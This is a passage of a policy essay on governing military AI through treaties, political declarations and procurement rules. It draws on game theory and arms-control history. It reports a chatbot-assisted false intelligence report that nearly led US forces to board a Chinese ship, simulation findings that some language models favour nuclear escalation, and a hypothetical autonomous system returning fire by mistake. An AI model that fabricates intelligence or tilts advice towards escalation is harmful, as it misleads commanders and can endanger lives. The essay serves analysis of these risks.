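# Combining binding and non-binding rules for military AI: national security and international stability

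## Military AI, hard law and soft law

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to choosing and attacking targets. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) cites an estimate that worldwide spending on it doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. States govern it with a mixture of older treaties on war in general, political declarations, national directives, purchase contracts and a few understandings between rivals. Only some of these are legally binding. Diplomats, officers and lawyers disagree about whether such a mixture can let armed forces keep the tools they think they need without making war, accidents or escalation more likely.

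There is no multilaterally agreed definition of AI, according to *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament office. Mishra and colleagues define AI as systems that perform tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as perception, learning, reasoning and decision-making. This working definition is adequate for most purposes.

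### What armed forces use AI for

Military uses of AI fall into five groups: weapons that select targets, decision support for commanders, cyber operations, nuclear command and control, and support functions. The groups differ in what can go wrong and in how much outsiders can see.

Weapons attract most of the attention in military AI. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. "Select" has a fairly mechanical meaning. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a stored target profile.

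On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had launched it towards a petrol station 14 km behind the front line, and it had no antenna they could use to contact it after launch. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, found that the drone's software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators learned this because the drone's minicomputer, a consumer model that sells from $249, was unencrypted. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine had documented from such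 a system.

The drone probably falls within the emerging definition of an autonomous weapon. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, reasonably calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomy, since people chose the petrol station and software chose only the aim point. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2016 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An automatic United Nations transcript of the group's last day, in September 2026, records the chair's interpretation of the definition, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when its users supply a category of targets and the system determines which object to attack. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation that the users themselves have identified. "Propane tanks near this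 petrol station" looks much more like a category than a particular target of that kind.

Both armies in Ukraine also routinely use a more limited capability, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator picks the target, and software keeps the drone locked on it for the final seconds after jamming cuts the radio link. These drones can have the same airframe, camera and computer as drones that choose their own targets. The two kinds differ in their software and in whether a person chose the target, which complicates any attempt to allow one and ban the other.

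In decision support, software finds or ranks information and a person decides what to do with it. The best-known current example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a project that the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to recognise objects in surveillance data. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a flagship element of NATO's intelligence and surveillance work. The magazine +972 and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israel Defense Forces deny using AI to identify terrorist operatives and describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Human approval formally distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons, but the distinction is weak if the officer has only a few seconds and no means of checking the recommendation.

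Armed forces already use AI to detect intrusions into their computer networks. Unal and Richard describe research on defences that respond to an attack without waiting for an operator. A defensive response that reaches into another state's network could easily look like an attack to the people who run that network.

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Governments publish little about AI in this area. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could give commanders better information faster but must never make their decisions for them. The worry is that a faulty warning could do nearly as much harm as a faulty order, because leaders may have only minutes to judge it.

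Support functions are the oldest and least controversial group. In the 1990s the United States used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan the transport of troops and supplies. More recently, researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations automatically.

Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) caution in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that not all military AI is an autonomous weapon, and not every autonomous weapon uses AI. For example, a gun that follows a fixed rule to fire at anything fast enough on its radar can meet the definition of an autonomous weapon without any learning software.

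### Hard law, soft law and degrees between them

Hard law is legally binding and consists of treaties, national statutes, and customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Soft law consists of written commitments, principles or guidelines that states accept without being legally bound by them. In practice, rules fall along a continuum between the two.

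Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, measure rules on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state, so that others can judge its conduct under legal procedures. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what the state must or must not do. Delegation is how far states have authorised a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

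Three instruments show the spread:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High: a standing system settles disputes |
| 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | High | Quite high | Almost none |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe | None: the parties declined to make it legally binding | Moderate | Little |

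The test ban treaty and the Helsinki act are at opposite ends of the first column but close together in the last. Neither gave a judge the power to decide who had broken the rules. Abbott and colleagues find the same pattern across the US–Soviet arms control treaties, which were binding and precise but gave outsiders little authority.

Even the obligations in such treaties are not absolute. Most arms control agreements copy a clause from the 1963 treaty that lets a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The clause limits withdrawal only loosely, though its drafters meant it as a limit because states might otherwise have claimed an unconditional right to leave.

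Precision does not always make a rule stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them more than a 55-mile-per-hour limit would. Vagueness matters more between states than on a road because few courts have authority over states, so the state that must obey a vague rule usually also decides what it means.

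When a state breaks a binding rule, an injured state can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures, whereas other states can respond to a broken soft commitment with complaints and political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this difference affects behaviour much when no third party has a strong role. They point out, however, that states take great care over the wording of their agreements, which suggests that governments think the difference matters.

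States can usually agree on soft law sooner than on hard law, and it restricts them less. They can revise it as they learn, which matters for a technology that changes every few months. Soft law can also lead to hard law. Many ideas in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was aspirational, became binding obligations in a later covenant.

*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) extends the term soft law to a defence ministry's procurement rules, because the ministry's buying power shapes what industry builds. This works for the ministry's general policy. But once a company signs a contract containing those rules, they bind the company under national law, even though they can still be soft law for the state.

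A hybrid architecture is a set of binding and non-binding instruments meant to work together to govern the same field. For example, a treaty might ban one type of weapon, while a military directive sets out how officers test the permitted types and a contract requires the manufacturer to keep the records those tests need. Current arrangements fall well short of this. Mishra and colleagues find no global agreement on military AI, only several overlapping non-binding frameworks, and nobody designed them to work together.

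### National security and international stability

National security here means a state's ability to protect its territory, people and institutions from attack and coercion, including the military capabilities this requires. International stability means that states have little reason to strike first or build up arms out of fear, and are unlikely to escalate by mistake.

National security and international stability often support each other, but the same weapon can serve one and damage the other. A drone without a control link helps its owner because the enemy has no signal to jam or trace to the operator. But nobody can call it back if a ceasefire begins or the target turns out to be wrong. Rivals who see such drones at the front also have good reason to build their own, a form of what theorists call the security dilemma. Rules need to account for these military advantages, or the armed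 forces that matter most will not join, and for the risks to stability, or all of them may be less safe.

### The law that already applies

Two bodies of existing law cover military AI without mentioning it. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all. It forbids the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. These rules apply whether a pilot or a program delivers the force.

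International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once a conflict has begun, whoever started it. Its main sources are the 1949 Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and custom. The rules on attack come down to a few duties:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
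- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

States apply these duties before any fighting by reviewing the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them. On the three dimensions, the duty is binding and moderately precise, and it delegates no authority to an outside body.

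Few governments deny that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. In its *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that this law "applies fully" to the development and use of these weapons. The experts also agreed that the law binds states, parties to conflict and individuals, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

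Disputes arise over how long a proportionality judgement remains valid, since the law sets no time limit. Proportionality is judged for a particular attack at a particular time. A soldier who fires a rifle makes that judgement moments before the bullet lands, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may make it an hour ahead, for an area and a type of target, and the area may fill with people in the meantime. The GGE's draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It says only that states "should" apply these limits, and it sets no values for them.

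The Zaporizhzhia strike illustrates the disagreement, because nobody could have cancelled the attack once the drone was in the air. One lawyer might say that existing law already covers the case, since the operators should not have launched that weapon at a city if they could not expect to limit its effects. Another might reply that a duty to cancel means little when users cannot reach the weapon, and that states need a specific rule, such as one requiring a working link or banning use near civilians.

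Governments and humanitarian bodies divide along similar lines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works to protect victims of war, wants the GGE's text to clarify how that law applies to autonomous weapons as well as restate it, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. The ICRC also wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Turkey takes nearly the opposite view. On the last day of the September 2026 session, its delegate said that references to human judgement and control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

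The same statement also showed that two governments can join consensus on one sentence and still have different duties under it. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its delegate insisted that the word "must" in the text, including on legal reviews, binds each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Turkey also refused to treat the wording as proof of customary law, which would apply to non-parties too.

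At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Who can make which kind of rule

The power to make these rules is divided among many bodies. The Security Council's decisions can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those five include the leading military users of AI. Other bodies can bind fewer actors, or can address many but only with recommendations.

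| Rule-maker | Binding rules it can make | Non-binding rules it can make |
|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | Security Council decisions, for all member states | General Assembly resolutions, such as resolution 79/239 (2024) on military AI |
| Treaty conferences | Treaties and protocols, for the states that join them | Agreed principles, such as the 11 that CCW parties adopted in 2019 |
| Alliances | Treaties among the members | Shared policy, such as NATO's principles of responsible use |
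| Governments | Statutes for everyone under their jurisdiction; orders and directives for their own forces | Strategies, ethical principles and joint political declarations |
| Defence buyers | Contract terms, for the supplier that signs | Procurement guidance and technical standards, until a contract includes them |

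## Why states race, and when restraint serves their security

Nobody can force the leading military powers to limit their use of AI, so they will accept a limit only if they expect it to make them safer. That depends largely on what each power fears from the others and on whether it would find out in time that a rival had cheated.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, and they may then arm in response. Jervis (1978) gave the classic account of this security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In his comparison, a householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars, but states have few options that harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large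 fleet, the British called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis agrees that the fleet was directed against Britain, but thinks the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the Royal Navy.

The dilemma can arise even when no government wants a war, because no authority above states can enforce their promises and leaders cannot bind their successors. Misperception makes it worse, because a government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rivals know this too, and so takes their objections as evidence of bad intentions. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them.

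Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake of trying to reassure an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War, and their attempts to reassure him contributed to a war that devastated Europe. Restraint works between states that mainly want to be safe, but it can be disastrous against a state bent on conquest. It is often hard to tell from outside which kind of state one is facing.

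The security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, and it nearly disappears when everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without frightening others. Forts, for example, cannot occupy foreign territory. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. Most weapons are harder to classify, as Jervis admits, and AI software is harder still. The same program for recognising aircraft could guide a gun on the roof of a power station or a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres into another country. It makes more sense to classify the whole system, including its range and warhead, than the software alone.

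AI adds a further difficulty because nobody knows how much difference it will make in a war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that this uncertainty has already encouraged an arms race. Policymakers who cannot tell how good AI weapons are may overrate them for fear of investing too little, and rivals then respond to the investment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments will look for conflicts in which to test the weapons.

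### Two games

In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). He meant that they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stay free. Jervis uses two simple games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, to work out when states will cooperate. In both, each of two states chooses whether to restrain itself or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for the state receiving them.

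| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain themselves | 3 each | 4 each |
| One state races alone | 4 for the racer | 3 for the racer |
| Both states race | 1 each | 2 each |
| One state restrains itself alone | 0 for that state | 0 for that state |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, racing is always the better choice for each state. A state gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraint if its rival holds back, and 1 by racing and 0 by restraint if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

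Repetition can change this. Suppose the states play over many rounds, and each restrains itself until it detects cheating, then races forever. Let the discount factor *d* be the value a state puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A patient government has a *d* close to 1, while one that expects to fall or to be at war within months has a much lower *d*. Let *k* be the number of rounds in which a state gains from cheating before the other side notices.

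- A state that keeps the deal gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total.
- A state that cheats gets 4 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth [4(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d).

Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3. If the other side detects cheating after one round, *d* has to be at least 0.33, which even a fairly impatient government would meet. If detection takes four rounds, *d* has to be at least 0.76, and if it takes eight, 0.87. Even with the same stakes and leaders, a deal that holds when detection is fast can collapse when it is slow.

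Restraint is also harder to sustain when the prize for racing alone is larger. If a lone racer got 6 instead of 4, the condition would become d^k ≥ 3/5, and *d* would have to be at least 0.6 with detection after one round and 0.88 with detection after four. A government that believes AI will decide future wars sees a large prize, whether or not it is right. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defence and strategy.

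A rival may doubt a threat to race forever, because the state that carries it out also drops from 3 to 1. And if one side mistakes a routine software update for a breach, the deal is over for good. With a milder punishment, the deal would be more likely to survive such mistakes, though the threat would deter less. Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then check at every step whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it has not.

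The **stag hunt** takes its name from Rousseau's description of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. A state whose rival holds back gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, so cheating brings no advantage here. But restraint is still risky, because a state that restrains itself alone gets 0.

Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to the other's restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint.

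States can escape this problem by making each side more confident about the other, for example with visits, advance notice of exercises or a hotline. They can also make misplaced trust less damaging. If a state that showed restraint alone got 1 instead of 0, because its defences could absorb the surprise, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to a half. This is why Jervis thinks that states which are hard to conquer find it easier to cooperate, because waiting to see what others do is less dangerous for them.

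States need different rules in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a political declaration is not enough by itself because each state gains by breaking it. A deal also needs quick detection of violations and a serious penalty. A legal obligation helps mainly if it brings inspections or penalties. A binding treaty with neither changes the payoffs little, beyond the damage to a state's reputation if it breaks its word. In the stag hunt, reassurance may be enough, and a non-binding text can provide it if the other side believes the text.

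The game that fits depends on the military use. As War on the Rocks points out, neither Washington nor Beijing wants an AI error to start a war, least of all a nuclear one. Keeping software out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons therefore looks like a stag hunt, so long as neither side sees an advantage in automating that decision. Giving up drones that keep attacking after jamming has cut their radio link looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, because either army in Ukraine would probably lose ground if it gave them up alone.

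A government cannot see its rival's payoffs, however, and the two may disagree about which game they are in. If one secretly believes that automated launch would give it an edge, the other's reassurances will not hold it back. Real rivalries also involve more than two players. A US–China bargain would have to hold whatever Russia, and the firms and smaller states that can build drones, chose to do.

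### Why states refuse to be inspected

If a deal depends on detecting cheating quickly, inspections are the natural remedy, but states rarely agree to them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why. It begins by arguing that fear of secret cheating cannot fully account for arms races, because a state can always prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspectors. If inspectors caught every violation at once, the two sides would not need to trust each other.

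Inspectors who visit a base to check for banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out and where its defences are weak. A workable deal has to be transparent enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. When the trade-off between transparency and security is severe, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each period the arming state can pay a cost *c* for a chance λ of acquiring the new weapon. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once. If it fails, the other side still detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the total benefit of the deal, which both sides lose if it collapses, and let *G* be how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapon than after being caught. As before, *d* is the discount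 factor. A deal without inspections can then work only if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − c

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose if it cheats, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Spies and satellites raise τ, which raises the left side. Inspections would raise τ further, but they would also improve the watching state's prospects in a war with the state under inspection. Beyond some point, the watching state does better to abandon the deal and use what it has learned.

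The model assumes that the watching state can miss real arming but never wrongly detects arming, an assumption that matters a good deal for AI.

Three historical cases support the theory, together covering almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak some of its forces were, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without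 inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited arms that each could monitor on its own.

Software makes the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 military technologies, nearly all of which have some civilian use. It considers how easy it is to tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If the two versions look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will see many things besides the one they came to check.

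| | Used for a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range ballistic missiles | Inspections reveal too much, but states need fewer of them. Examples: warships, military aircraft |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate close inspection. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements. Examples: drones, cyber weapons |

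AI for choosing targets seems to fall in the dead zone on nearly every test that Vaynman and Volpe propose. The first test is physical properties, and software has no size or shape to photograph. The second is whether military and civilian versions develop along different paths, but recognition models for cars and for drones use much the same methods and chips. The third is distinctive deployment, such as the underground silos that set missiles apart from civilian space rockets. A targeting model can run on an ordinary small computer, like the consumer device inside the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The last test is how fast a civilian system can become a military one, and with software this can take only as long as loading a file.

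If two states agreed to ban drones that choose their own targets, inspectors would have to examine the drones' code to be sure of compliance, and they might learn from it how to fool the drones. The owner could also reinstall the banned version after the inspection.

This does not rule out every agreement. Vaynman and Volpe hold everything except technology constant, and they do not claim that technology decides the outcome. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that a deal on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could work even with an imperfect balance between transparency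 and security. For ordinary military AI, inspectable limits should therefore rest on things an outsider can see, such as a weapon's range or where an army uses it.

### How AI could cause a crisis

Even a state that wants restraint can end up in a war it did not choose, and AI creates some new ways for this to happen. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an alarming case from spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. A false intelligence report, written with a chatbot's help, circulated in the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

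Four people told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two people said aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not look into where the intelligence had come from until shortly before the operation.

They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI twice. The analyst first gave a chatbot a mixture of secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The second use probably did as much harm as the first, because an error that would have affected one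 analyst in a chat window gained the authority of earlier, reliable reports in the same format.

It is unclear how close this came to war. All the accounts trace back to CNN's anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command that supplied the intelligence answered CNN's questions. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The remark that the report "almost started a war" was one person's judgement. A boarding would have been a serious incident, but China might well have responded only with protests. Analysts also made bad mistakes long before chatbots existed. Still, several people independently described an armed operation that was about to begin, and a late check stopped it.

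The mistake may not be isolated. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, and officials described growing pressure to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express. Analysts and officials also said no single set of guidelines covers how they should use AI. A treaty would do little about these problems. An internal rule requiring analysts to label AI-written findings and a second person to check them against the raw intelligence would be much more likely to catch such an error.

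The episode also shows a weakness in the model of inspections, which leaves out false alarms. Intelligence services would watch for cheating on an AI agreement. If their tools falsely detect violations, a state could punish a rival that had complied.

Another worry is the advice AI might give leaders in a crisis. War on the Rocks reports that some large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), including the Chinese model DeepSeek, are more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A staff that asked such a model for courses of action might receive a list tilted towards escalation.

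The simulations are weak evidence about real crises because nobody dies in them and a model's answers can change with the wording of the scenario or the options it is given. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers the same scenario, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their choices. A model's tendency to recommend escalation matters much more if officers fail to notice it than if they reliably reject it.

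Autonomous weapons could also escalate a crisis. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous system patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. The example is hypothetical, but AI systems are known to often perform badly in conditions that differ from their training, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. A targeting system that passed its tests in Europe might misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its owner might not find out until fighting had begun. China expressed similar concerns in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which mentions strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts, according to War on the Rocks.

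### The case that AI makes states safer

Many officers and officials think AI's security benefits outweigh these dangers, and they have serious arguments. The first is that AI could make attacks more precise, and Mishra and colleagues expect it to reduce how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. Some systems are designed specifically to prevent harm. They watch for civilians entering the area or symbols marking humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they detect them. If such systems work, a ban on AI in targeting would lead to more civilian deaths. However, Mishra and colleagues present most of this as plausible rather than proven, and greater precision would not necessarily reduce deaths, because an army that can find targets faster may attack more of them.

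The second argument is that AI can help a state defend itself against a stronger enemy. Ukraine used software from the US company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. Mishra and colleagues write that during the liberation of Kherson in 2022, this showed Ukrainian forces where Russian troops were and allowed precise long-range strikes. These attacks were meant to recover occupied land. Jervis argues that even a state with no wish to expand may need offensive weapons to regain territory lost in the opening stages of a war. In stag hunt terms, such tools also reduce the harm from misplaced trust.

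Better warning may be the strongest of these arguments. Jervis counts warning systems among the few purely defensive military tools, since they cannot invade anyone. Software that sorts satellite images quickly could give leaders more time to think in a crisis. It could also help a state notice cheating sooner without sending inspectors, and in the prisoner's dilemma the speed of detection determines whether a deal holds. These benefits depend on accuracy, as the affair of the Chinese ship shows. Software good enough to spot an approaching attack could also find the missiles a rival relies on to strike back, which would give the rival more reason to fire early.

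The deterrence argument is less convincing. According to Mishra and colleagues, autonomous weapons let a state project power cheaply and make its threats more credible without mobilising large forces. This helps the state making the threat, but slow, visible mobilisation gives other states time to prepare or negotiate. Jervis argues that a peaceful state can keep fewer weapons in ordinary times because it expects to see an attack coming. If swarms of cheap drones can attack with little preparation, a peaceful state will have to stay armed all the time, which its neighbours may see as a threat.

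Speed is the reason governments give most often for racing. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff advanced AI tools at every classification level. The analyst who misidentified the ship's cargo was using this kind of tool. American officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind China, according to The Indian Express. They may be right about the danger, but Chinese officials can say the same about the United States, and each side can then use the other's programme to justify its own.

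## How earlier arms control combined binding and non-binding rules

Despite these pressures, rivals have limited their weapons many times, usually by combining a treaty with political pledges, export guidelines and informal promises. The arrangement that slows the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted for more than fifty years, while the one that limited tanks and artillery in Europe has collapsed.

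### Why states choose one form or the other

A treaty makes a promise more credible because each party stakes its reputation on keeping it. According to Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, governments sometimes choose informal agreements instead to avoid a visible national pledge, bypass the politics of ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, or stay free to change or abandon a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union settled even the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 informally, and for years the US government did not admit that it had promised to remove its missiles from Turkey.

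An informal agreement can also hide a disagreement. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement on how the superpowers should behave towards each other. Lipson describes the text as vague and says it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". Two governments that sign a vague text on military AI could easily make the same mistake, each believing that the other has accepted its reading.

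Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, review the research on how states choose between binding (hard) and non-binding (soft) law. States tend to use hard law when they have much to gain from cooperation and cheating could do serious harm. A treaty can also gain supporters at home, because courts and campaigners can hold the government to it once parliament has written it into national law. Soft law is more attractive when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain or ratification would be difficult. Some legal scholars add that punishments between states usually hurt both sides, so a government that expects violations, including accidental ones, may prefer a type of agreement with milder penalties.

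Shaffer and Pollack think scholars rely too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is the main obstacle. States often disagree about which deal to make. The invented payoffs below illustrate this problem, which game theorists call the battle of the sexes.

| What happens | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the rule A prefers | 4 | 2 |
| Both adopt the rule B prefers | 2 | 4 |
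| They adopt no common rule | 1 | 1 |

Neither state would cheat on a rule once both had adopted it, because both payoffs would drop to 1. But B may refuse A's rule in the hope of getting its own. Suppose B values next year's payoff at *d* = 0.9 of this year's, and A will eventually give in. Accepting A's rule permanently is worth 2/(1 − d), or 20, to B. Holding out for *n* years and then getting its own rule is worth (1 + 3d^n)/(1 − d), which is more than 20 if *n* is ten or less. If the rule covers only the next five years, holding out is worthwhile for at most three. Permanent, binding rules can therefore take longer to negotiate even when everyone wants an agreement.

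### How soft rules help or damage binding ones

Non-binding rules often prepare the way for binding ones. UNESCO adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity in 2001 and a binding convention on the same subject in 2005. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces several requirements of the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. However, the Act exempts military systems, so it is a precedent for turning guidelines into law but not for doing so with military AI.

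Non-binding rules can also settle how states read a treaty. In 2001, members of the World Trade Organization declared that its agreement on intellectual property should be interpreted in a way that supports public health. Other non-binding rules can fill gaps, as nuclear exporters did when they listed the equipment that a treaty had mentioned only in general terms.

Shaffer and Pollack show that governments also use soft law to undermine hard law. World trade rules restricted the EU's ability to keep out genetically modified foods, so the EU promoted more favourable principles in the body that sets international food standards, hoping that trade judges would take them into account. Shaffer and Pollack (2011), in *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security*, find a similar pattern in disputes over the legality of nuclear weapons and over the use of force to stop atrocities. They argue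 that soft-law pronouncements made fundamental rules less clear in both cases.

Binding agreements can serve the same purpose, particularly for a strong state. After other governments created the International Criminal Court, the United States negotiated over 100 bilateral treaties to exempt its forces from liability.

Shaffer and Pollack expect binding (hard) and non-binding (soft) law to support each other when powerful states broadly agree, and to work against each other when they disagree about who should bear the costs. Soft law then loses some of its advantages, because diplomats fight over each word in case somebody later uses it against them. Turkey's insistence in September 2026 on what "must" meant in a draft on autonomous weapons looks like an example.

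A non-binding text can also delay a treaty. Governments under pressure at home may act in a weak forum to satisfy campaigners while avoiding stronger rules elsewhere. This motive is hard to prove, because a government that sincerely sees non-binding rules as a first step would act in much the same way.

Shaffer and Pollack also borrow a distinction between compliance and effectiveness. A state complies when its conduct matches the rule, but the rule is effective only if it changes what the state does. A ban on something nobody wanted to do could have perfect compliance and no effect.

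### Conventional forces in Europe

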